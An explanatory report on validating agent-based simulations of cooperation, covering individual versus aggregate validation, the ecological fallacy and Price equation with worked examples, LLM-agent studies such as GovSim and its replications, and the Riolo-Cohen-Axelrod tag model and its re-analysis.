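# Individual-level and aggregate-level validation in agent-based simulations of AI cooperation

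## What cooperation simulations measure and what validating them means

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which a population's behaviour results from many agents acting by their own rules, rather than being programmed in advance. Social scientists have used such models for decades to study traffic jams, epidemics, housing segregation and, very often, cooperation, where each agent could gain by exploiting the others but the group does better if nobody does. Axtell and Farmer describe the usual procedure in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*. The modeller specifies a population of agents and their possible behaviours, lets them interact, and observes how the population as a whole behaves.

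An agent's decision rule maps what it observes and remembers to what it does. In older models, this rule is written in code, such as "cooperate if your partner cooperated last time". Since 2023, a fast-growing number of simulations have used LLM agents, whose choices come from prompting a large language model. The program describes the situation in words (the rules of the game, what happened in earlier rounds, and sometimes a personality) and extracts a move from the model's text reply. Nobody wrote down an LLM agent's decision rule, so researchers can't read it from the program as they can with a coded agent and have to find out what it is.

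### Three games

Much of this work uses one of three games. The payoffs below are typical ones, and individual studies vary them.

In the **Prisoner's Dilemma**, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points; if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, defecting in one round can lead the other player to stop cooperating in later rounds, so rules that depend on past moves start to matter.

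The **public goods game** extends the problem to a group. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player who contributes *c* tokens earns

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (total contributions).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and generates 1.6 for the group, including 0.4 for themselves. Each player earns 32 if everyone contributes everything and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

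In the **shared-resource game**, how much the agents take now determines how much is available later. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes, each agent's payoff is its catch, and whatever remains after a round doubles, up to the ceiling of 100. If each takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the stock recovers fully, so they can repeat this indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 remain and grow back to 50. If the agents split all of that equally in the next round, each finishes with 25 tonnes, whereas agents who take 10 tonnes a round have 30 each after three rounds. Researchers usually report how many rounds the resource lasts.

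### Inside one run

A run is one complete execution of a simulation from its starting conditions. In the invented run below, four agents play five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in fixed pairs, agent 1 with agent 2 and agent 3 with agent 4. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Share cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | D | 75% |
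| 2 | C | D | C | D | 50% |
| 3 | D | C | C | D | 50% |
| 4 | C | C | C | D | 75% |
| 5 | C | C | C | D | 75% |
| Points | 14 | 14 | 0 | 25 | |

The program stores a trace, which is the full record of what each agent saw, said and did. For LLM agents, this includes every prompt and reply. A published result would normally give just a few aggregate-level quantities, which describe the whole population, such as a cooperation rate of 65%, an average of 2.65 points per agent per round, and perhaps a curve that dips and recovers. A real study would average these over many runs.

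Individual-level quantities describe one agent and can distinguish agents with identical totals. Agents 1 and 2 each cooperated in four rounds out of five and earned 14 points. But from round two onwards, agent 1 made the same move agent 2 had made in the previous round, while agent 2 defected after a round of mutual cooperation and then cooperated straight after agent 1 defected. Agent 1 looks like a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates more when others have cooperated more, but the evidence is limited because only one of its five moves came after a defection by agent 2.

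### Growing a pattern

*Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 1999) sets the best-known standard for what agent-based models explain. Epstein argues that to explain how a social regularity arises, a modeller has to show how the local interactions of many different agents could generate it. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." A proof that a state is stable, meaning that no agent in it wants to change its behaviour, may explain why the state lasts, but not how the population reached it.

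Epstein says explicitly that a set of rules that generates a pattern is only a candidate explanation, and can be a weak one, though the motto is sometimes read to mean that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. He gives the example of a mathematical procedure that draws a very convincing black spleenwort fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, then more of the tip, which is not how any fern grows. When different rules generate the same outcome equally well (equifinality), Epstein thinks choosing between them takes further work at the level of the individual, possibly in a psychology laboratory.

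Aggregate data can still rule out candidate explanations. Epstein and his collaborators simulated the Anasazi households of a valley in Arizona between 800 and 1300 AD, using rules that depended only on the environment. The simulated population followed the main turning points of the real one, including a crash around 1300, but it never vanished from the valley as the real population did. Epstein suggests this may mean that subsistence alone did not drive the Anasazi out.

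Marchionni and Ylikoski argue in *Generative Explanation and Individualism in Agent-Based Simulation* that growing a pattern proves only that the assumptions could produce it. To learn which assumptions are responsible, the modeller has to vary them systematically and see what changes. Marchionni and Ylikoski side with the sociologists Macy and Flache, who answered Epstein's motto with "If you don't know how you grew it, you didn't explain it." The paper's example is a model of the Marseille fish market that generates both of the market's puzzling features, loyal buyers and persistent price differences. The modellers varied only one condition, so the question of what produces those features remains largely open.

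How closely a model agrees with data is a separate matter from what it explains, and in 1994 Robert Axtell and Epstein had already proposed a scale for it. Each level includes the ones before it. Applied to a public goods game it looks like this:

- **Level 0**, a caricature of reality. Agents on a screen visibly give and withhold.
- **Level 1**, qualitative agreement with aggregate patterns. Average contributions start at a middling level and decline, as they commonly do among people.
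- **Level 2**, quantitative agreement with aggregate data. The average contribution in each round matches the measured one.
- **Level 3**, quantitative agreement with individual behaviour, both across the population at one moment and over time. The simulation has the right mix of steady givers and free riders, and single agents adjust to their group as single people do.

Axtell and Farmer recall Milton Friedman's argument that a model can be useful at the aggregate level even if it gets the individual agents wrong. They also allow that there may be fundamental limits to how well any method can predict individuals. Friedman's argument seems right for someone who only wants the average of a population that doesn't change.

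### Two questions under one name

"Individual-level validation" covers two different questions, and studies of LLM agents often leave unclear which one they mean.

One question is whether simulated agents behave like individual humans. It arises whenever the agents stand in for people, and answering it requires human data, as in comparisons of simulated and human players in a networked Prisoner's Dilemma. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, warn against relying on transcripts to answer it. Developers of role-playing agents mostly aim for coherent speech that stays in character, and an agent can speak convincingly as a voter or a patient while making decisions in a way that no voter or patient does. Li and Tao note that many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text.

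The other question is whether an AI agent follows the decision rule that researchers attribute to it. Here the agent doesn't represent a person. It may be a negotiating or pricing agent that a company intends to use, and people want to know what it will do. Comparing it with human data doesn't answer this question, because an agent can be quite unlike a person and still follow the rule researchers describe, or match human choices closely while following a different rule.

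This matters most when somebody moves the agent to a new population. Agent 4 in the run above defected five times against agent 3, which never defected. That record fits both "always defect" and "defect until the partner first defects, then cooperate for good". More rounds with agent 3 would not show which rule agent 4 follows, because agent 3 never defects. Suppose agent 4 plays five rounds against a copy of itself instead. Under the first rule, the pair never cooperates. Under the second, both copies defect once and then cooperate four times, a rate of 80%. A developer who tests an agent among cooperative partners and then releases it among strangers is in much the same position, and the cooperation rate from the test is little guide to the rate after release.

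### What researchers do in practice

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies that used interacting LLM agents to simulate human social behaviour. Fifteen relied solely on subjective assessment, and 22 used it as their main method. Subjective assessment includes asking people whether the output seems believable, asking another LLM the same question (which is circular, as Larooij and Törnberg say), and informally comparing results with well-known social patterns. About half of the studies included some objective check against outside evidence. For instance, Xie and colleagues compared LLM agents' play with human play in the Trust Game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return.

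The reviewers judge studies by operational validity, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. They want validation to test the mechanism or outcome that the model is about, to use human data or pre-registered experimental benchmarks, and to hold over multiple runs. Even the studies with objective data rarely met this standard. A common fault was to test something irrelevant to the claim, such as the style of the generated text when the claim was about how people influence one another. A cooperation study would make the same mistake if it had raters judge whether the agents' bargaining sounds natural and then drew conclusions about how the agents respond to defection.

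Comparison with known patterns carries a further risk for LLM agents. Their training data includes scientific literature, so a model may reproduce a published finding because it was trained on that finding. The risk must be especially high for the classic cooperation games, because so much has been written about them.

The count is limited because one person did all the coding and the literature search dates from March 2025. In the abstract of the April 2025 preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) wrote that even the most rigorous validation failed to show operational validity adequately. The published article is somewhat milder. More important for this report, the reviewers left out studies that did not aim to model human behaviour. Their figures therefore bear on whether LLM agents resemble people, and don't measure how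 often researchers check the decision rules of AI agents studied for their own sake.

### Capability, prediction and explanation

If a group of LLM agents reaches 65% cooperation, the result demonstrates that these agents are capable of it. A researcher might also predict that they will do it again under similar conditions, and can test that prediction with more runs. Explaining the result requires a mechanism, which is a causal account of how the agents' decision rules and interactions produce it. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, argue that work on LLM simulations tends to conflate demonstration, prediction and explanation. They point out that a barometer helps to predict the weather without producing it. They also borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply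 numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way.

Zhao and colleagues' scale runs from a sandbox with no stated target, through a simulation that reproduces a defined phenomenon, to one with a hypothesis about what produces the phenomenon, and finally to one with evidence that could show the hypothesis to be wrong. Many studies that place LLMs in games aim only at reproduction. Zhao and colleagues don't object to this when the purpose is to find out what the models can do. It becomes a problem when someone uses such a simulation to say what would happen under untested conditions, because that is a claim about causes. The 65% might come from agents that punish defection, but it might equally come from a prompt that mentions teamwork or from the way the program pairs the agents.

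The older literature on cooperation gives some reason to take this seriously. Zhao and colleagues cite Northcott and Alexandrova, who counted over 16,000 articles on the Prisoner's Dilemma since 1960 and judged that the game had largely failed to explain real social phenomena. Eckhart Arnold reached a similar conclusion about thirty years of simulations of the repeated game.

The scale sets no standard for the quality of evidence, as its authors acknowledge, so a study can reach the top level on weak evidence. It is also slightly awkward to apply to AI agents studied for their own sake, because much of it concerns how parts of a simulation correspond to people and institutions outside it, and these agents need no human counterpart. But the agent tested still has to be the same one that people will later use. Companies can change a model or its hidden instructions without announcement, so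 a rule that researchers establish for one version may not hold for the next.

Zhao and colleagues single out a confusion they often found, in which researchers show that their agents work properly and treat this as support for a claim about the group. For example, an agent that can recall all of its partner's past moves has the memory that retaliation requires, but it may never retaliate. Even if it does, the group may be cooperating for some other reason.

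## How a correlation between populations can misstate what agents do

Suppose a researcher runs many simulated populations and finds that those with more reputation trackers (agents that check how a partner has treated others before dealing with it) also cooperate more. Tracking reputations may still not make an agent more cooperative, and may even make it less so, because the finding compares populations, not individual agents. Statisticians call a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation. Treating one as a fact about the individuals in the groups is the ecological fallacy, a name that dates from a 1958 paper by Hanan Selvin.

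### Robinson's census figures

The classic demonstration is W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census to compute the same correlations for individuals, for states and for the Census Bureau's nine regions.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
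| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black Americans aged ten or over were illiterate, against about 3% of white Americans. Most people in both groups could read, so race predicted an individual's literacy only weakly. Someone who saw only the regional correlation would think race predicted literacy almost perfectly.

In the second row, even the sign of the state-level correlation is wrong. Roughly 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and that −0.526 should be about −0.46, which is still negative.

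Robinson explains how this can happen using figures for New England, which had 6,702,000 residents aged ten or over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals give the two percentages (1.1% and 3.6%) that go into the ecological correlation, but they don't show how many of the 76,000 Black residents were illiterate. The percentages would be the same if none or all of them were. The census recorded the number as 4,000. Without such a count, many different individual correlations fit the same ecological one.

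Robinson noted that sociologists mostly used ecological correlations, which are calculated from group-level data, because they had no data on individuals. People who run simulations usually have individual data, since the trace records what every agent did.

A correlation between groups is meaningful to someone who wants to know about groups, so Robinson went too far in hoping his paper would prevent "the future computation of meaningless correlations". *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* objects that in medicine the phrase "ecological fallacy" has become shorthand for distrust of any area-level measure. Sociologists also speak of a group effect when a characteristic of the group changes what happens to an individual, and *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* gives this as a reason not to ignore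 the group level even if causes ultimately act on individuals.

### Splitting the covariance

The two levels can be separated exactly. Let *x* be some trait of an agent and *y* its cooperation. Write *x̄*g and *ȳ*g for the averages in population g, and *x̄* and *ȳ* for the averages over all agents. An agent's distance from the overall average is its distance from its own population's average plus that population's distance from the overall average:

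*x* − *x̄* = (*x* − *x̄*g) + (*x̄*g − *x̄*)

The same holds for *y*. The total covariance is the average, over all agents, of (*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*), and substituting the split versions gives four products. Two of these multiply an agent's distance from its population's average by a number that is the same for everyone in that population. Distances from an average always sum to zero, so both products vanish, leaving

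Cov(*x*, *y*) = average of Covg(*x*, *y*) + Cov(*x̄*g, *ȳ*g)

where larger populations count for more, in proportion to their size. The first part comes from differences between agents in the same population and the second from differences between populations. Robinson's own formula is a version of this for correlations. It makes the ecological correlation a weighted difference between the correlation among all individuals and the average correlation within areas.

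Dividing a covariance by the variance of *x* gives a slope, the expected change in *y* for one more unit of *x*. The variance of *x* splits in the same way as the covariance, so if *B* is the fraction of that variance that lies between populations,

pooled slope = (1 − *B*) × within-population slope + *B* × between-population slope

A pooled slope, the one a researcher gets by putting all agents in one spreadsheet and ignoring where they came from, is therefore a blend. To estimate the two slopes separately, the researcher can fit

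*y* = *a* + *β*W(*x* − *x̄*g) + *β*B *x̄*g + *u*g + *e*

Here *β*W is the slope among agents in the same population, and *β*B is the slope across population averages. The term *u*g is the effect of anything else that sets population g apart, and *e* is the remaining variation between agents. If the researcher enters *x* instead of *x* − *x̄*g, its coefficient is still *β*W, but the coefficient on *x̄*g becomes *β*B − *β*W. This is the group effect, the difference in cooperation between agents with the same trait value whose population averages differ by one unit.

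Neither slope in the regression is necessarily causal. If the populations with many reputation trackers also use a better language model, *β*B will include the benefit of the better model. The precision of *β*B also depends on the number of populations. Three populations of a thousand agents each provide plenty of data for *β*W but only three data points for *β*B.

### A worked example with reputations

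Suppose every agent cooperates with probability

0.2 + 0.8*s* − 0.1*R*

where *R* is 1 if the agent tracks reputations and 0 if it doesn't, and *s* is the share of its population that does. There is a plausible story behind these numbers. A tracker sometimes refuses to cooperate with a partner that has a bad record, which lowers its own cooperation a little. But when many agents keep track, a bad record is expensive, so everyone has more reason to cooperate. Assume that the populations are large, so that one agent's own trait hardly changes *s*.

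Three populations of equal size have *s* at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Share that tracks | Trackers cooperate | Non-trackers cooperate | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The averages rise by 0.42 while the share rises by 0.6, a slope of +0.7. Within every population the slope is −0.1.

For the pooled slope, the shares are 0.3 below the mean, at the mean and 0.3 above it, so the variance between populations is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. The variance of a yes-or-no trait within a population is *s*(1 − *s*), which gives 0.16, 0.25 and 0.16, or 0.19 on average. Then

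pooled slope = (0.06 × 0.7 − 0.19 × 0.1) / (0.06 + 0.19) = 0.092

so about +0.09. The three population averages lie exactly on a line, which makes the ecological correlation a perfect 1.0. If each agent makes a single choice, the correlation among individuals is only 0.09.

All three slopes are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision. A platform designer deciding whether to introduce reputation tracking for everyone needs the +0.7 slope. Going from 20% trackers to 80% raises cooperation by 42 percentage points, provided that the formula is causal and nothing else differs between the populations. A developer about to release one agent into an existing population needs the −0.1 slope, which is the direct effect of the agent's own trait. If the developer adds tracking because populations with more trackers cooperate more, the agent will cooperate less than it would have without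 tracking.

The pooled slope of +0.09 is useful for predicting whether an agent will cooperate when its population is unknown. If an agent drawn at random from the three populations tracks reputations, the best estimate of its chance of cooperating is about 60%, against 50% if it doesn't. Trackers cooperate more often in this comparison because most of them live in the cooperative population. The slope depends on which populations the researcher simulated. With shares of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the same decision rule, it is about −0.08.

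Simpson's paradox occurs when a relationship in pooled data reverses inside every subgroup. *Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications* cites the best-known case, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the early 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap arose because women had applied more often to the most competitive departments. Unlike the ecological fallacy, which Robinson's sociologists risked because they had only averages, Simpson's paradox can mislead a researcher who has complete data on every individual but ignores which group each belongs to.

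The regression above recovers the whole formula from the traces, with a coefficient of −0.1 on the agent's own trait and, when *x* is entered directly, +0.8 on the population's share.

### When cooperation spreads by selection

The populations in the reputation example have a fixed membership, but in many simulations of cooperation, agents with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves after each generation. The cooperation rate can then rise even though no agent changes its behaviour and defectors do better than cooperators in every group.

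George Price published the standard way of accounting for this in 1970. Let *z* be an agent's trait (1 for a cooperator, 0 for a defector), *w* its number of offspring, *w̄* the average number of offspring, and Δ*z* the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. The change in the population's average trait, Δ*z̄*, then satisfies

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of (*w* Δ*z*)

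The covariance captures selection, since it is positive when cooperators leave more offspring. The last term captures offspring that differ from their parents, for instance through random mutation. It is zero when offspring are exact copies. The covariance splits into two levels just as before. For exact copies and groups of equal size,

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*g, *Z*g) + average of Covg(*w*, *z*)

where *Z*g is the share of cooperators in group g and *W*g is the average number of offspring per member.

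Suppose there are two groups of 100 agents. Everyone in the first group benefits from its many cooperators, but in both groups a defector leaves 0.2 more offspring than a cooperator.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Offspring per defector | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
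| Cooperators after | 160 of 204 (78.4%) | 20 of 116 (17.2%) | 180 of 320 (56.25%) |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises overall, because the group where most of them live grows much faster. In the two-level equation, the between-group covariance is 0.3 × 0.44 = 0.132 and the average within-group covariance is −0.032. They sum to 0.1, and dividing by the average of 1.6 offspring gives 0.0625, the rise of 6.25 percentage points. A researcher who compares the overall average offspring of cooperators (1.8) and defectors (1.4) might conclude that an agent has more offspring if it cooperates, but in either group it has more if it defects.

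The gain doesn't last if the groups never mix. With these offspring numbers held constant, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 68% after five generations and is below half after fifteen, because defectors have taken over the group that makes up nearly the whole population. Cooperators need a process that keeps grouping them together. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* models one such process, in which separate patches start with different proportions of two strains, the strains grow, and the patches then pool. One strain's share falls in every patch but rises in the pooled population.

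The same thing happens in real bacteria. In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) engineered two strains of *E. coli*, one that produced a substance useful to all the bacteria around it and one that used the substance without producing any. They set up groups with different starting mixtures of the two strains. Non-producers grew faster within each group, yet the overall share of producers rose. They also showed that chance could create the differences between groups that this result requires. When each group starts from only a few cells, some groups start with many producers and others with few.

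The Price equation accounts for change without identifying its causes. If group 1 had grown faster because it started with more food, and happened to contain more cooperators, all the terms would be the same. To find out whether cooperation causes the growth, the experimenter has to set the proportion of cooperators in each group and keep everything else equal.

### GovSim and the skills of language models

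*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited study of LLM agents, compares populations in a way that can lead readers into the ecological fallacy. It introduces GovSim, a simulation of the shared-resource game. One version is the five-agent fishing lake described earlier, with conversation added. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, learn what everybody caught, and talk. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses for good, and a run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same mathematics but replace the lake with sheep on a pasture or factories on a river.

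All five agents in a run used the same language model. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs per version. Runs with GPT-4o did best, lasting 9.3 months on average, and 53% of them lasted all 12 months. Of the 13 models in the main results, eight averaged less than two months. With several of these eight, including Llama-3-70B, the agents took the entire resource at the first harvest in every run.

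To find out why some societies lasted longer than others, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four skill tests outside the simulation, each with 150 problems generated from a template. For each test, they then related the models' scores to how long their societies survived, using R², the fraction of the variation in survival time that a straight-line fit to the scores accounts for.

| Skill test | What the model has to do | R² |
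|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | Work out next month's stock if each agent takes a given amount | 0.69 |
| Sustainable action | Choose its own catch, without talking to anyone | 0.92 |
| Threshold, with assumption | Calculate the largest sustainable catch, told that all agents take equal amounts | 0.76 |
| Threshold, with beliefs | Calculate the same thing without being told what the others take | 0.82 |

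These relationships are strong. The abstract concludes that most models fail because they cannot form and analyse hypotheses about the long-term effects of their actions, but the main text says only that the analysis suggests this.

Each data point here is a model, so the correlation is between populations. The five agents in a population are copies with the same score, so the variance of *x* within populations is zero and the within-population slope can't be estimated, however many runs there are. The correlation supports a prediction about groups made up entirely of one model. If a new model scores well, five copies of it will probably keep the lake alive. The correlation provides no evidence about what a skilled agent does among unskilled ones, or about the effect of improving one skill in a model and leaving the rest alone. Models that are good at this arithmetic also tend to be larger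 and better at following instructions and negotiating, and any of these could matter more. Five of the 13 models account for nearly all the variation in survival, which makes it even harder to separate these explanations.

When Llama-3-70B was told that all agents take equal amounts, it calculated the sustainable catch correctly in 97% to 100% of problems, depending on the version. When asked how much it would take itself, it chose a sustainable amount in 0% to 4%. It could do the calculation, but its decision rule seems not to have used the result. The sustainable-action test comes closest to measuring the decision rule, which fits with its having the highest R², 0.92. But its question is also nearly the same as the one agents face at the first harvest, before they have had any chance to talk, and for the models that emptied the lake at once, the game ended with that harvest. The R² may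 therefore be high partly because the test and the simulation measure the same decision.

### Changing the prompt instead of comparing models

GovSim also includes experiments that keep the model the same, and these are better evidence about causes. In one, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to every agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Survival rose by four months on average. But the sentence also states the sustainable amount, so it gives agents both a moral perspective and a number they would otherwise have to calculate. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried other prompts and concluded that the improvement comes mainly from the number.

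In another experiment, preventing the agents from talking to each other increased overuse by 22% on average, but the effect varied a lot between cases. Societies of Claude 3 Opus agents lasted 10.2 months on the pasture with conversation and 2.3 without it, but on the river they lasted 1.0 month with it and 3.8 without. An agent's response to conversation apparently depends on what the conversation is about, which the average doesn't show.

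Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishing version of the study with eight of the original models, three runs each, and the same models succeeded as before. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also largely reproduced the original results, and found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio and colleagues found that some recent small models sustain the resource too, which weakens the original claim that only the largest models succeed. Curvo and colleagues checked that claim and the effect of universalization but not the link with skill tests, so their agreement with the original shouldn't add much confidence in the skill explanation.

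One added experiment counts against the explanation that weak arithmetic caused the fishery to collapse. The agents were housemates who had to remove accumulating trash instead of limiting their catch of fish, but the mathematics was equivalent. Five models that had failed every fishing run, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, lasted 12 months in every trash run. Weak arithmetic should have caused trouble in both games. The trash story may make the sums easier, but it seems more likely that the models have different habits about fishing and housework. The agents discussed taking turns in the trash game but never in the fishing game.

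The link between skill and cooperation in GovSim doesn't carry over to other games. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* pairs this result with Li and Shirado's finding that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. In GovSim, as Piatti and colleagues point out, even a selfish agent has a reason to preserve the lake if it cares about its future catch, but in a single round of the public goods game, a selfish agent that reasons correctly contributes nothing. Better reasoning could therefore increase cooperation in one game and reduce it in the other without any change in the agent's goals.

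### Mixing models in one group

Curvo and colleagues also ran groups that mixed two models, which adds the variation within groups that the original comparison lacks. They combined GPT-4o-mini, whose own societies collapse after one month, with models whose own societies last all 12 months.

| Group | Average survival in months | Runs lasting 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | All |
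| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | One in three |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | None |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | None |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | None |

In the traces of one run, a GPT-4o-mini agent called Luke caught 20 tonnes in the first month, twice the sustainable amount. A DeepSeek-V3 agent suggested a limit of 10 tonnes each, and Luke agreed to stick to it if everyone else did. More generally, GPT-4o-mini agents cut their catch after the first discussion when most of the group ran on a stronger model. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can influence weak ones.

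That may well be right, but societies made up only of GPT-4o-mini empty the lake in the first month, so they have no second harvest to compare with. The agent might have cut back because it saw the catch figures and the shrinking stock, not because of what the others said. A run in which the DeepSeek-V3 agents fish as usual but stay silent would help to distinguish these explanations.

The last row of the table gives the strongest reason not to judge a model only by how groups of that model perform. Groups made up entirely of DeepSeek-V3 or entirely of GPT-4-turbo lasted 12 months without any overuse, with average catches of 119.4 and 120 tonnes per agent, respectively, out of a possible 120. With a single GPT-4o-mini in the group, the DeepSeek-V3 societies still lasted 12 months, but the GPT-4-turbo societies collapsed in about four. The single-model runs couldn't reveal this difference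 because no agent overfished in them.

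## Different decision rules that produce the same cooperation

The DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo societies looked alike until an overfishing agent joined them. Their initial similarity is an example of equifinality, in which different decision rules produce the same aggregate outcome. Equifinality also occurs in simulations where every agent follows a few lines of code.

Suppose the average contribution in a public goods game starts at 10 tokens and falls by 10% a round, to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on. In a large population, any of these rules produces that curve:

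- Every agent starts at 10 and then contributes 90% of what it contributed itself in the previous round.
- Every agent starts at 10 and then contributes 90% of its group's average in the previous round.
- Half of the agents start by contributing all 20 of their tokens and the other half never contribute. Each round, one in ten of the remaining contributors stops for good.

Measures of fit can't distinguish between the three rules, because they compare the simulated curve with the observed one, and all three rules reproduce the observed curve exactly. When the data are noisy, choosing the rule that fits best can even favour the wrong one, since a rule with more adjustable parameters can usually follow a curve more closely.

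A researcher can identify the third rule from individual contributions, because its agents contribute either 20 tokens or nothing. The first two rules look the same even in individual records, because every agent contributes the same amount in each round. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene, such as by making one member of a group of four always contribute 20. Agents that follow the first rule ignore that member, and their contributions still decline towards zero. Agents that follow the second rule raise their contributions from 10 to about 13.8 and stay there.

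### Helping agents with similar tags

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated agents that have no memory and can't learn how others have behaved. Each agent has a tag, which is an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 that others can see, and a tolerance. When agent A has the chance to help agent B, it does so if

|tag of A − tag of B| ≤ tolerance of A

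Each of the 100 agents gets three chances per generation to help a randomly chosen agent. Helping takes 0.1 points from the helper and gives the recipient 1 point. The program then compares each agent's score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer leaves an offspring, which inherits its tag and tolerance. In 10% of cases the offspring gets a new random tag instead, and in 10% its tolerance changes slightly. The program sets any negative tolerance to zero.

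Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents took 73.6% of their chances to help. Riolo and colleagues explain this by the rise and fall of clusters. By chance, a few agents with similar tags and fairly low tolerance help each other, prosper and multiply until they make up 75–80% of the population. Tolerance in the cluster drifts upwards, from about 0.010 to 0.027 on average. Eventually a mutant appears whose tag is close enough to receive help from the cluster but whose tolerance is too low to return it. Its descendants take over and become the next cluster, after a temporary fall in helping. Riolo and colleagues conclude that agents can sustain cooperation by helping others who are sufficiently similar.

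The explanation leaves out what happens at a tolerance of zero. An agent with zero tolerance still has to help anyone with exactly its own tag, because the difference between their tags is zero, which is not greater than its tolerance. Ten generations after a cluster became dominant, 97% of its members shared one tag. These agents could not refuse each other, so they did not face the Prisoner's Dilemma that the option to refuse would have created, in which an agent earns 0.9 points when both help but 1 point when only the other one does.

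Allowing tolerance to fall very slightly below zero makes refusal possible. With that one change, the rate of helping drops from 73.6% to 1.48%.

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the model from its published description and found the same weakness another way. They replaced "less than or equal to" with "less than" in the rule for helping, so that an agent with zero tolerance helps nobody. Helping fell to 0.0% for every cost and number of chances they tried.

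Rebuilding the model also showed that the description omits who reproduces when two agents have equal scores. Edmonds and Hales tried three ways of settling ties. This table gives the percentage of chances to help that agents took.

| Version of the model | Random choice | Current agent stays | Other agent replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chances per generation, as published | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
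| Two chances per generation | 42.6 | 4.4 | 49.6 |
| Three chances, every tolerance fixed at zero | 75.3 | 0.0 | 75.4 |
| Three chances, slight noise in inherited tags | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

The first row shows equifinality, with all three versions giving the same result to the last decimal place. A researcher who checked only this headline result would have called all three successful replications. Their results differ in the second row, and since the original paper reported 4.3% for two chances, its program probably let the current agent stay.

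The third row tests whether tolerance matters by fixing it at zero, so that agents help only those with an identical tag. Under two of the tie rules, they help slightly more often than before. Under the remaining rule they never help, because no two agents start with the same tag. Nobody helps, so all scores are equal, every agent keeps its place, and no copies ever appear. Tolerance therefore does matter under this rule, which the original version probably used, but perhaps mostly because it lets some agents score higher early on and so produce the first copies.

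In the last row, offspring have tags very close to their parents' tags but not identical. If cooperation depended on agents helping similar others, this small difference should have mattered little, but helping almost disappears. Edmonds and Hales conclude that the model shows only that cooperation can persist when agents must help others with an identical tag and can copy themselves exactly, which is narrower than the original claim.

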